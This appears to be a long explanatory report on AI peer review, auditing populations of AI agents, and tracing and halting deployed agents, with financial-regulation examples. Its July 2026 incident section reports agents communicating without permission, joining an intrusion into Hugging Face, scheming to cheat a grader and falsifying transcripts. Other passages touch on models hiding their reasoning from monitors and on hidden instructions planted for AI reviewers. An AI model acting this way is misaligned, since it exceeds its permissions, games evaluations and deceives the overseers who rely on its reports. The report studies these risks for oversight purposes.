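Delays can increase well before submissions exceed what reviewers can handle. Suppose a journal can check 11 papers a week on average and receives 10, with papers arriving at random and some taking much longer to check than others. In the standard model of such a queue, the average paper takes 1/(11 − 10) weeks, or one week, from arrival to decision. If submissions rise by 8%, to 10.8 a week, the average becomes 1/(11 − 10.8), or five weeks. If they rise by 20%, to 12 a week, the queue grows by about one paper a week unless the journal checks papers at least 9% faster.

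Most journals would probably spend less time on each paper rather than let a queue grow forever, and this makes the problem harder to see. Suppose a field receives 100 papers, 20 of them seriously flawed, and careful reviewers catch 16 of the 20. The field publishes the other 84 papers, of which 4, or about 5%, are flawed. Submissions then double to 200, with 40 seriously flawed, while reviewers' hours stay the same. If the rushed reviewers catch only half of the flawed papers, the field publishes 180 papers, of which 20, or 11%, are flawed. It also publishes twice as many sound papers, so whether science has gained depends on how easily readers can avoid the flawed ones and how much later work builds on them.

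### Trials of AI reviewers

AI can speed up checking research as well as writing it. Törnberg argues that agents could continuously replicate and re-evaluate published results. Institutions might reward this work with review credits, as his MoltJournal is meant to do, but the credits are useful only if the checks are good.

*Can LLM Feedback Enhance Review Quality?* (Thakkar et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 that tested whether AI could improve human peer reviews. An AI system commented on more than 20,000 reviews, for example when a reviewer had been vague or seemed to have misunderstood the paper. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, and researchers who compared the versions blind found the revised ones more informative. More informative reviews don't necessarily catch more errors, though, and the feedback adds work for reviewers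 who are already short of time.

AAAI, a large AI conference, gave each of nearly 23,000 papers one clearly labelled AI review for its 2026 edition, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). The system produced all the reviews in less than a day. It gave no scores and did not replace any human reviewer. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. The trial shows that writing reviews no longer has to be the bottleneck in peer review, but a review that people like can still miss a serious error.

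Some kinds of replication also take much less work than they used to. CORE-Bench, which Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. The best agent initially completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By December 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 95%. A journal could run this check on every paper that comes with code. It would catch numbers that the code does not produce, but not a badly chosen sample or invented data. Replicating a laboratory experiment still takes time for physical steps such as growing cells.

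Using the same model to write and review papers would lose much of the benefit of AI review. If authors' agents find and fix the serious errors in 80 of 100 flawed drafts before submission, 20 flawed papers reach the journal. A reviewer that runs on a different model and independently catches 80% of those would let four through, but one that runs on the same model may miss the same errors as the authors' agents and could let through as many as 20. Authors could also hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Chen and colleagues raise this risk for agents that settle prediction markets from public documents.

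Paying reviewers for accuracy is difficult because nobody yet knows which papers are right. Chen and colleagues mention peer prediction, a method from 2005 that rewards a reviewer whose report helps predict another reviewer's report. This encourages honest work when reviewers are independent, but two copies of one model could make the same mistake and still be rewarded, because their reports would predict each other very well.

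Keeping people involved doesn't automatically solve these problems. In 106 experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. An editor can make a decision worse by overruling a good AI review or trusting a bad one.

### Whether checking keeps up

The share of published papers with serious errors is a better measure of whether checking is keeping up with production than the length of journals' queues, because reviewers can keep a queue short by reading less carefully. Each year, a field could pick accepted papers at random and pay specialists to examine them thoroughly, with access to the data but without knowing who or what had reviewed them. Reliably detecting a rise in the share from 10% to 15% would take about 700 papers a year. If the share stayed level or fell while output grew, checking would be keeping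 up.

Journals could find out whether AI reviewers were responsible for the rise in flawed papers by assigning them to a random half of submissions. Some willing authors could also submit papers with planted errors, such as a wrong statistical test or a control group that differed from the treated group. Editors would withdraw these papers before publication. The trial should compare an AI reviewer from the model family the authors used with one from another family, and both with a human reviewer. If AI reviewers caught most planted errors but the audits still found more flawed papers each year, they would be missing the harder errors that now matter.

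Researchers would also need to follow what happens after publication. They could record what share of the most heavily used findings had an independent replication within two years, and how long later papers took to stop relying on a finding that had failed to replicate. They would need separate figures for each field, because checking could easily keep up in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof, and in studies that share their code, but fall further behind in medicine, where a new trial needs new patients.

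## How to test a population of AI agents before it is used

A population audit examines a set of AI agents together, ideally before anyone depends on them. Testing one agent alone, however thoroughly, may reveal little about how a thousand such agents will behave together. It misses biases that appear only when agents interact, as in the naming game, and it can't show whether different agents make mistakes on the same cases.

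### An audit that every agent passes alone

Suppose a savings app wants to give 1,000 customers AI agents that can move their money without asking (all the numbers in this audit are invented). The customers keep equal sums at the same bank, which can repay 300 of them in a day. Four language models each run 250 of the agents.

The auditors first choose an outcome for the whole group and a way to tell whether it is right. Here, a sound bank should not run out of cash because of a misunderstanding, and customers should withdraw their money from a failing one. The auditors write 100 news stories about a sound bank and 100 about a failing one, so they know the right answer each time, and they don't show the stories to the agents' developers.

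The outcome should also mean the same thing at every group size, which rules out unanimity. If each agent is independently right 99% of the time, ten agents are all right about 90% of the time, but 1,000 agents almost never are, even though no agent has become less accurate.

The mix of models and instructions in the test should match what customers will use. If one model ran 400 of the 1,000 agents instead of 250, a single mistake by that model could exhaust the bank's cash.

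Each agent first reads the stories about sound banks alone. It wrongly withdraws after four of them, so it scores 96%, above the 95% pass mark. The auditors then compare which stories the agents misread. (For decisions such as order size, they could use the correlation method of Ross and colleagues.) Two unrelated agents with four mistakes each would share at least one about 15% of the time, but all four only about once in four million tests. In this audit, agents on the same model misread the same four stories, and agents on different models never misread the same story.

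Next, the auditors let the agents act together, varying the group's size and what the agents can see. The app can show each agent how many customers have withdrawn that day, and agents withdraw too if they see the number reach 50. This is sensible for each customer, since the last people to leave a failing bank may get nothing. For the small group, the auditors scale the bank down so that it can repay 12 of 40 customers.

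| Test on 100 sound-bank stories | Most withdrawals after one story | Stories after which the bank ran out of cash |
|---|---|---|
| 40 agents, withdrawals visible | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 agents, withdrawals hidden | 250 | 0 |
| 1,000 agents, withdrawals visible | 1,000 | 16 |
| 1,000 simple programs with unrelated mistakes, withdrawals visible | 1,000 | About 7 |

Each misreading makes a quarter of the agents withdraw. In the small group, ten agents withdraw, too few to alarm the rest. In the full group, 250 withdraw. The bank could have repaid them, but the other 750 see how many have withdrawn and do the same. The bank therefore fails after 16% of the stories, although no single agent misread more than 4% of them.

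The last row shows that the running count is dangerous even without shared mistakes, which roughly double the harm. About 40 of the simple programs withdraw after a typical story, but chance pushes the number to 50 or more after roughly seven stories in 100. Hiding the count would prevent these runs, but the auditors would have to rerun the failing-bank stories before recommending that, because an agent that misreads a true warning may need the count as a second warning.

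Changing one thing at a time, as Törnberg proposes for matched populations, makes such causes easier to find. The auditors should also test sudden shocks, such as a convincing false report that reaches every agent at once, or only the agents on one model. And they should show some of the stories to real customers, in groups whose members can see one another's withdrawals. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether agents cause more runs than people do.

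Finally, the auditors repeat every test, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. If a population fails in 10% of runs, there is about a 12% chance of seeing no failures in 20 runs, but only about a 0.5% chance in 50. The audit should report the spread of results as well as the average. An average of 16 bank failures could mean 16 in every run, or 80 in one run out of five and none in the others, and the two cases call for different remedies.

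### When a small simulation predicts a large one

One full-size run on the sound-bank stories takes at least 100,000 decisions, so auditors will want to learn as much as they can from smaller groups. That is risky because, as Flint and colleagues found, a small group's choice can be a poor guide to a large one's. In August 2026, Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, proposed a way to work out beforehand which effects will survive in a larger group. They add up the routes by which agents influence one another:

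effect in a group of N = sum over routes of (share of decisions the route reaches × change in behaviour when it does) + interactions between routes

Researchers can often calculate the share from the simulation's code. They can measure the change in behaviour by testing individual agents on single decisions. If they can't measure this change for one of the routes, Wu and Xiao make no forecast for the whole group.

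In one simulation, gossip had much less effect in a large group than in a small one. The agents followed simple rules: anyone whose partner refused to share told four others, who then shared less with that partner. In a group of ten, a relevant warning reached 75% of decisions, and sharing fell by 39 percentage points. In a group of 1,000, warnings reached 1.3% of decisions, and sharing fell by 0.7 points. Dividing the fall by the reach gives a little over 50 points in both cases, so the effect shrank because warnings reached a smaller share of decisions, while agents who heard one reacted about as strongly as before. When a public record replaced private gossip, warnings reached about 93% of decisions, and sharing still fell by 48 percentage points in the large group.

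Repeat meetings matter in a similar way, because an agent can return a favour only to someone it meets again. Wu and Xiao's agents met random partners for 50 rounds at a time, so an agent in a group of ten would meet each of the others five or six times on average, while an agent in a group of 1,000 would probably never meet a given partner. Cooperation that relied on returning favours collapsed once groups reached between 20 and 40 agents, and it recovered when the researchers kept the same agents paired. When agents dealt only with their neighbours, a stable minority went on cooperating in groups of ten to 100,000.

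Wu and Xiao also found that the group size at which the effect of gossip fades is proportional to the number of agents each message reaches multiplied by how long the message lasts. Messages that reached six agents and lasted ten rounds failed in groups of about 63, as did messages that reached three agents and lasted 20 rounds. An earlier version of the experiment, in which agents could remember only 20 warnings, did not follow this rule. New warnings may have pushed out old ones before they expired, but the two versions also differed in another way, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

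A simulation can also stop too early. Suppose one agent's news passes from neighbour to neighbour around a ring, one step in each direction per round. After 50 rounds it has reached everyone in a group of 20 but only 101 agents in a group of 2,000. A researcher who stopped there might conclude that news doesn't spread in large groups, when it only needed more time. Running the large group for longer would show whether the news keeps spreading.

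The same problems appear with language models. Wu and Xiao planted one agent that always refused to share. In a group of eight, the resulting gossip led to ten refusals in return. In a group of 64, the gossip did not affect any of 945 decisions.

With language models, the wording of a fact can decide whether group size matters. When Wu and Xiao told agents only how many participants had complained about a partner, the stated size of the group made no detectable difference, but it did when they added the percentage. A DeepSeek model never shared with a partner whom 3 of 8 participants had complained about, but shared 88% of the time when it was 3 of 1,000. The agents in the savings app also react to a count. Their threshold is 50, which a pilot with 40 customers can never reach. If the app had shown percentages and agents had withdrawn at 20%, the small pilot would have failed too, which would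 have warned the auditors.

Wu and Xiao wrote down their predictions before running the tests but did not register them with anyone outside the team. All 20 values they predicted for one outside simulation were exactly right, but that simulation involves no chance, so the result mainly confirms that they derived the values correctly. For another published model, they predicted the right kind of collapse, but it happened at more than twice the predicted group size. They also wrongly expected Claude Sonnet 5 to ignore group size even when it saw percentages. The method is therefore more useful for choosing which group sizes to test than for replacing the tests. The language-model results all come from one kind of sharing game.

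### Stress exercises with many firms

Financial regulators had the same difficulty with firms long before AI agents. An ordinary stress test measures whether one bank could survive a shock, but not how the bank's response would affect others. The Bank of England (2024) therefore ran what it called the first system-wide exploratory scenario, with about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms. It described a sudden geopolitical shock lasting ten business days and asked each firm how the shock would affect it and how it would respond. It then combined the answers and went back to the firms over more than one round.

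The later rounds make the exercise informative. Suppose ten funds each plan to raise £1 billion by selling the same bonds, but buyers will take only £4 billion. Each plan looks reasonable on its own. The first round reveals the £6 billion shortfall, and in the second the funds can respond, perhaps by trying to sell sooner.

The real exercise found mismatches of this kind. Many funds and insurers expected to borrow more cash against their government bonds, but banks were generally unwilling to lend it. Firms sold sterling corporate bonds faster than the market could absorb them, while the government bond market could just about absorb the sales there. In *The SWES*, a speech about the results, Foulger (2024) concluded that firms can each behave rationally and still create a risk together.

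A second exercise, now under way, covers private markets, meaning companies and loans that don't trade on public exchanges. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year global recession for 46 participants. After the first round, the Bank tells them how the others acted overall, and they may revise their answers. The Bank plans to publish the final report in 2027.

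Neither exercise was about AI agents. Parliament's Treasury Committee called for stress tests specific to AI, and Breeden (2026) replied in April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that the Bank of England was developing AI scenarios to inform its wider stress testing. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that, according to an unnamed source, turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next exercise, and that the Bank had made no decision.

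In an exercise on AI agents, a firm should run its agents through the scenario instead of guessing what they would do. A firm can usually say how its own traders would act in a crisis, but it may not know how its agents would. The Bank could also restart the agents with no memory of the first round and repeat the scenario with one detail changed, which wouldn't work with human traders because they would remember the first round.

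### Project Logos

Breeden's letter also mentioned work with other countries to simulate when trading agents herd. Two months later the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, launched a project with that aim, together with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated financial market in which some portfolio managers are language-model agents and others follow fixed rules. The central banks want to see how the language models interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints over time, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

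According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the team will also examine whether agents amplify shocks in a stressed market and try ways of changing their behaviour. The team plans to produce a working prototype and a report. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not published any results.

Comparing language models with managers that follow fixed rules should help explain why managers sell together. If both kinds do so when the simulation imposes the same loss limit, the limit is probably the cause, as in Kohli's simulation of advice agents. If only the language models do, the cause is more likely to be how they read the news. But this comparison can't establish whether language models herd more than human fund managers, and BIS does not mention human participants.

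### Changing models, test behaviour and simulated people

An audit applies to specific model versions, which developers replace every few months. A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same. In Wu and Xiao's tests, the share of agents that helped a partner they knew nothing about rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days, although the researchers had requested the same model. The direction of most effects was steadier. A complaint about the current partner still reduced sharing, and a complaint about someone else still made no difference.

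Auditors should therefore be wary of any result that depends on a narrow margin. When withdrawals were hidden, the savings app passed because at most 250 customers left and the bank could repay 300. If an update led two of the models to misread the same story, 500 would leave. The app's owner could rerun a short set of stories after each update and repeat the whole audit if the answers change.

Agents may also behave differently when they can tell that they are in a test, as Riemer and colleagues warned about pricing agents. Wu and Xiao told each agent that it was a participant in an "exchange study", which may have encouraged it to act as people do in published experiments. Auditors can vary such clues and check whether behaviour changes. They can also give agents live information and record their decisions without carrying them out. This makes the test harder to recognise and would show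 whether agents make the same choices at the same time. But it can't reproduce a run or a crash, because the agents' withdrawals aren't carried out and so can't alarm others.

The savings audit assumes that customers leave their agents alone, but in a real panic some would override them. Auditors could ask language models to play the customers, though the answers would show how the models respond, which may differ from how customers would. Wu and Xiao point out that language models are not a substitute for human participants just because both can react oddly to percentages. They also cite a review in which some collective behaviour reported in simulated societies disappeared or reversed once researchers applied basic standards of validity. Where the result depends on how people respond, the auditors need to observe real people, even if only a few hundred.

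### Conclusions a simulation can support

A failed audit is stronger evidence than a passed one. If a realistic mix of agents empties a financially sound bank in a simulation, the designers have found a way for that to happen and can look for the same conditions in the real system. A pass shows only that the population did not fail under the stories, sizes and shocks the auditors thought to test.

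Simulations are better at comparing designs than at predicting losses, as with Kohli's remedies for market falls. The savings audit gives a reason to prefer a hidden count to a visible one, provided the failing-bank stories don't reverse the result. The figure of 16 failures in 100 is much less trustworthy because it depends on which stories the auditors wrote, and nobody knows how often such stories will appear in real news. A regulator therefore can't use it to estimate how likely a run is next year.

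The app's owner could learn more by making predictions before launch and then adding customers in stages. Suppose the audit predicts that no story will make more than 25% of agents withdraw. If the app has 100 customers and 40% of agents withdraw after an ordinary news report, the audit has missed something, and the owner can find out what before the other 900 customers join.

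## How to trace, investigate and halt AI agents in use

Even if agents pass an audit before launch, people need ways to find out what goes wrong later and to stop it. Suppose the savings app from the previous section launches with its withdrawal count hidden. One afternoon, 400 of its 1,000 agents withdraw their customers' money from a sound bank that can repay only 300 customers in a day. A human auditor would want to know who operated each agent, which model and version it ran on, what it read, what it did, which other agents it communicated with and who could have stopped it.

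### The operator and the model

The app knows its own customers, but the bank may see only 400 payment instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that would give the bank more information. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it, much as a licence plate links a car to its keeper. An agent identifier picks out one running copy of an agent and lists facts about it. Copies need separate identifiers because two agents on the same model can have different users, tools and histories. The list can include certificates, which are checked claims about, for example, what data the agent collects or how much it may do without asking. The issuer can revoke a certificate that is no longer true.

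An identifier is useful only if other services recognise it, so a bank gains little from being the first to ask for one. An identifier also can't show whose instructions the agent was following, since an outsider may have hidden instructions in a web page the agent read. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home can leave the identifier off.

A compulsory register of agents and their operators would have the same weakness, because the people most worth finding would be the least likely to sign up. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't require registration. An investigator puts a distinctive phrase, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the company running the model searches its records for the phrase to find the account responsible. Simple phrases worked almost perfectly when operators weren't trying to hide. For operators who filter or reword incoming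 text, the paper proposes canaries that depend on meaning, so removing them also makes the agent worse at its task. The method still needs a company that can search its records, and there may be none if the operator runs the model privately.

In the savings example, the model records are more helpful than the operators' names, because the operators are 400 unconnected customers. All 250 agents on one model withdrew within a minute, while the other 150, on different models, withdrew half an hour later. Törnberg recommends recording which model produced each contribution, partly because this helps expose correlated errors. The record needs to include the model's exact version as well as its name.

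### What the agents read, did and told one another

An action log lists what an agent read, which tools it used, what it did and when. The logs of the first 250 agents show that they had all just read a report about a failing bank with a similar name. This suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. If someone has kept the report and the same model version, the auditor could test this by running that version many times with and without the report.

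The other 150 agents had read the report correctly. Their logs show that they then visited a public forum where some of the first group had posted about withdrawing. The app's designers had hidden the withdrawal count but hadn't considered the forum. An auditor who looked only at the app's messaging system would conclude that the two groups had never been in contact.

Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better able to control what their reasoning shows. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening faster than the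 researchers expected.

Incident reports can connect cases that seem minor to the individual companies involved. Chan and colleagues suggest that both people and agents should be able to file them. The number of reports is a poor measure of how often agents cause harm, because it also depends on who notices and what the press covers. One entry in a public database, OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), is about a speech. It qualified because trading agents could plausibly cause serious harm, although none had in this case.

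### The July 2026 incident

Investigators had to answer most of these questions about real agents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks and intended each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, where they studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents.

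About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. METR suggests that this common background may be why agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. Because of it, the 700 agents that joined the intrusion also made far fewer than 700 independent judgments.

The messages show that the agents developed shared conventions over a few days. They took names, labelled their questions and answers, and used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage joint work. One agent set up a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. Another apparently had the same idea about five hours later, when the main message board had become crowded, and this time the practice spread.

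On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing messages cryptographically, in effect creating their own agent identifiers. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed that name, but not who operated the agent. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The messages also show an informal hierarchy. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. An auditor deciding which agents to stop first would need this chain of assignments, which is hard to see in any single agent's log.

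METR used AI to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the intrusion during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 hoped to learn about the program that graded their tasks, and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. Many agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the group.

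Much of this work was based on a shared mistake. Many agents had impossible tasks and wanted to cheat the grading program. They had already found answers that would have passed, but they believed that the program would also check their transcripts and disqualify them. They got this idea from a research paper about the test, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check. Hundreds of agents exchanged messages for days without correcting the error.

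METR's investigation left some questions open. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their authors and estimated that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. But most transcripts had small gaps, so they covered only a little over 90% of that activity. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. It doesn't know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the intrusion, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, so it can't say what they would have done next. METR had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated, so it could not test explanations by running that model again.

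METR had so much text to analyze that it had to rely heavily on AI, and it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. The model overlooked a large amount of data at one point and often accepted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but was not confident it could tell. An investigator could reduce this risk by having a model from another company repeat part of the analysis.

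OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The agreed questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should answer both questions and could take weeks or months.

The days before the incident also show that a pause achieves little if the cause of the problem remains. Agents had already been communicating without permission in June. In early July, OpenAI paused several evaluations, fixed one weakness and moved to a clean system, which erased the old messages. The first new agents in METR's records started on the evening of 7 July, and some were communicating without permission within about 20 hours. They can't have learned this from the erased messages, so the more likely causes are the models' training and the test conditions.

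### Stopping agents

Different people can stop an agent, and each has control over only part of what it does.

| Action | Who decides | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an agent from one service | The service | The agent's activity everywhere else |
| Switching off an operator's agents | The operator | Other operators' agents, and any orders already placed |
| Withdrawing a model | The company running it | Agents on other models or on downloaded copies |
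| Halting trade on an exchange | The exchange, usually under a preset rule | Trading elsewhere, and communication between agents |

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of an agent that malfunctions and starts to spam forums and overload websites. A website can cancel the agent's access, but the agent can move on to another site, and its owner may not be watching. If every service could see the same identifier for the agent, the other sites could refuse it too. They would need a way to check complaints first, or a business could shut out a competitor's agent by reporting it falsely.

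Stock exchanges already have automatic halts. In the US, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, the market closes until the next day. Falls of 7% triggered the pause four times in March 2020. A pause gives investors time to check the news and lets buyers see that prices have become attractive.

The prospect of a halt can also make people sell sooner. Suppose 100 agents each plan to sell £1 million of shares evenly over the next five hours, or £20 million an hour in total, and buyers can absorb £30 million an hour without a sharp fall. The index then drops to just above the level that triggers a halt. If half the agents decide to sell everything before trading stops, sales in the next hour rise to £60 million, twice what buyers can absorb, making a halt much more likely. Agents that run on the same model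 might all make this calculation at once.

This may have happened in China in January 2016, when the stock exchanges began pausing trading after a 5% fall and closing for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day. Three days later it reached both again within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. Investors also had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency, so it is hard to tell how much the rule contributed.

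A kill switch that stopped only AI agents would let people keep trading, but it would require a way to tell agents' orders from everyone else's, such as the separate channels for agents that Chan and colleagues propose. Switching agents off would also remove their buy orders, which could make prices fall. Suppose that over the next hour agents want to sell £40 million of shares and buy £60 million, while people want to sell £70 million and buy £50 million. Buying and selling balance at £110 million. With the agents switched off, people want to sell £20 million more than they want to buy, so the price falls. The switch could also stop an agent halfway through a pair of trades meant to offset each other, leaving its user with an unintended risk.

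The trigger is just as difficult to design. Breeden raised the possibility of halting trade across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. A rule based on prices can halt trade within seconds, but it can't distinguish a fall caused by a faulty model from one caused by bad news that agents have understood correctly. Finding the cause takes much longer. In mid-August, METR was still receiving important records about the July intrusion.

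### Rules in force and proposals

Existing trading rules cover many AI agents because they apply to any system that makes trading decisions, however it works. EU rules that took effect in 2018, which the UK largely kept after leaving the EU, count trading as algorithmic if a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. A language model that chooses its own trades fits this definition. Firms that trade this way must test their systems, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, so each firm must already have its own kill switch. In the US, brokers with direct access to an exchange must check orders against preset limits before sending them, whether a person or a program produced them.

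These rules apply to firms but not to customers who connect agents to their personal accounts. They also reveal little about monoculture, because when an algorithm makes a trading decision, an EU firm identifies the algorithm in its report by a code that the firm itself assigns. Ten firms whose agents all ran on one model would therefore report ten different algorithms.

*Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets out what the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects of firms, technology companies and social media platforms that offer agents. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) explains that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules even if another company supplied the AI. They should understand how much autonomy a system has and how to control it in real time, including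 in a crisis. A technology company may itself need authorisation if its agent gives financial advice or makes payments.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers' agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed the agent to do, and who would bear the loss if the bank accepted a payment the agent should not have made. Each firm therefore has to find its own solution to the problem that shared identifiers are meant to solve.

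Making each firm responsible for its own systems may not be enough when many systems cause harm together. In the savings example, the app's maker, the bank and the model companies might each have met their obligations, and each customer's agent moved only that customer's money. None of these companies would clearly be liable for the bank running out of cash.

Most of the other measures that authorities discussed in 2026 are still proposals. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, began consulting in June on sound practices for adopting AI. Breeden said that current rules did not anticipate autonomous agents and that more sophisticated rules may be needed. In January, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see approach" for exposing the public to potential serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank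 of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Controls on algorithmic trading in the EU and UK, and US order checks and market-wide halts | In force |
| UK firms' responsibility for the AI they use | In force, with FCA expectations for agents published in November 2026 |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Consultation opened in June 2026 |
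| UK rules on payments made by agents | Treasury consultation planned as of June 2026 |
| Market-wide kill switch for faulty AI | An option that the Bank of England raised for study |
| Shared identifiers for agents | Proposed by researchers |

### Privacy and human approval

A log detailed enough to explain an agent's decision may include its user's salary, messages and medical history. Chan and colleagues point out that linking an agent to a person doesn't require publishing the person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a legal case, or could confirm that a real person is responsible for the agent without naming them.

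Auditors need different records for different questions. To find out whether agents on one model make the same mistakes, a regulator needs the model version, the time and the action, but not the user's messages. Totals can be enough to measure the pressure agents put on a market, as with Kohli's privacy-preserving fragility index. Explaining a particular decision, or discovering that agents have been communicating, requires the content itself. Someone has to decide how long to keep that content before knowing whether it will be needed. Keeping what an app's agents read for only a week protects customers, but leaves investigators unable to explain a problem discovered a month later.

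Companies also have secrets to protect. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of agents' reasoning and removed some figures, although METR says it disclosed all important redactions. Independent investigators can work with confidential records, but readers have to trust their findings without seeing all the evidence.

Human approval would prevent some mistakes, but Breeden considers relying on it for everything an agent does unrealistic. If the savings app's 1,000 agents each took 50 actions a day and a reviewer needed 30 seconds for each action, the app would need about 52 reviewers working eight-hour days. Most reviewers would approve almost everything they saw and might soon stop reading carefully. Agents can also act faster than any reviewer. In the July incident, one agent announced a risky step on the message board and gave the others about 40 seconds to object.

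Random checks take much less work and are effective against repeated misconduct. Reviewers who looked at 2% of actions would have an 87% chance of seeing at least one violation by an agent that broke a rule 100 times, but only a 2% chance of catching an agent that broke it once. A single payment can empty an account, so the app could require approval for large, irreversible transfers and check a sample of the rest afterwards. Chan and colleagues suggest building ways to undo agents' actions, which would leave fewer decisions waiting for a person's approval. Unlike identifiers, these tools can help even if few other companies adopt them. But reversing withdrawals wouldn't help customers who had already seen them and rushed to take out their own money.
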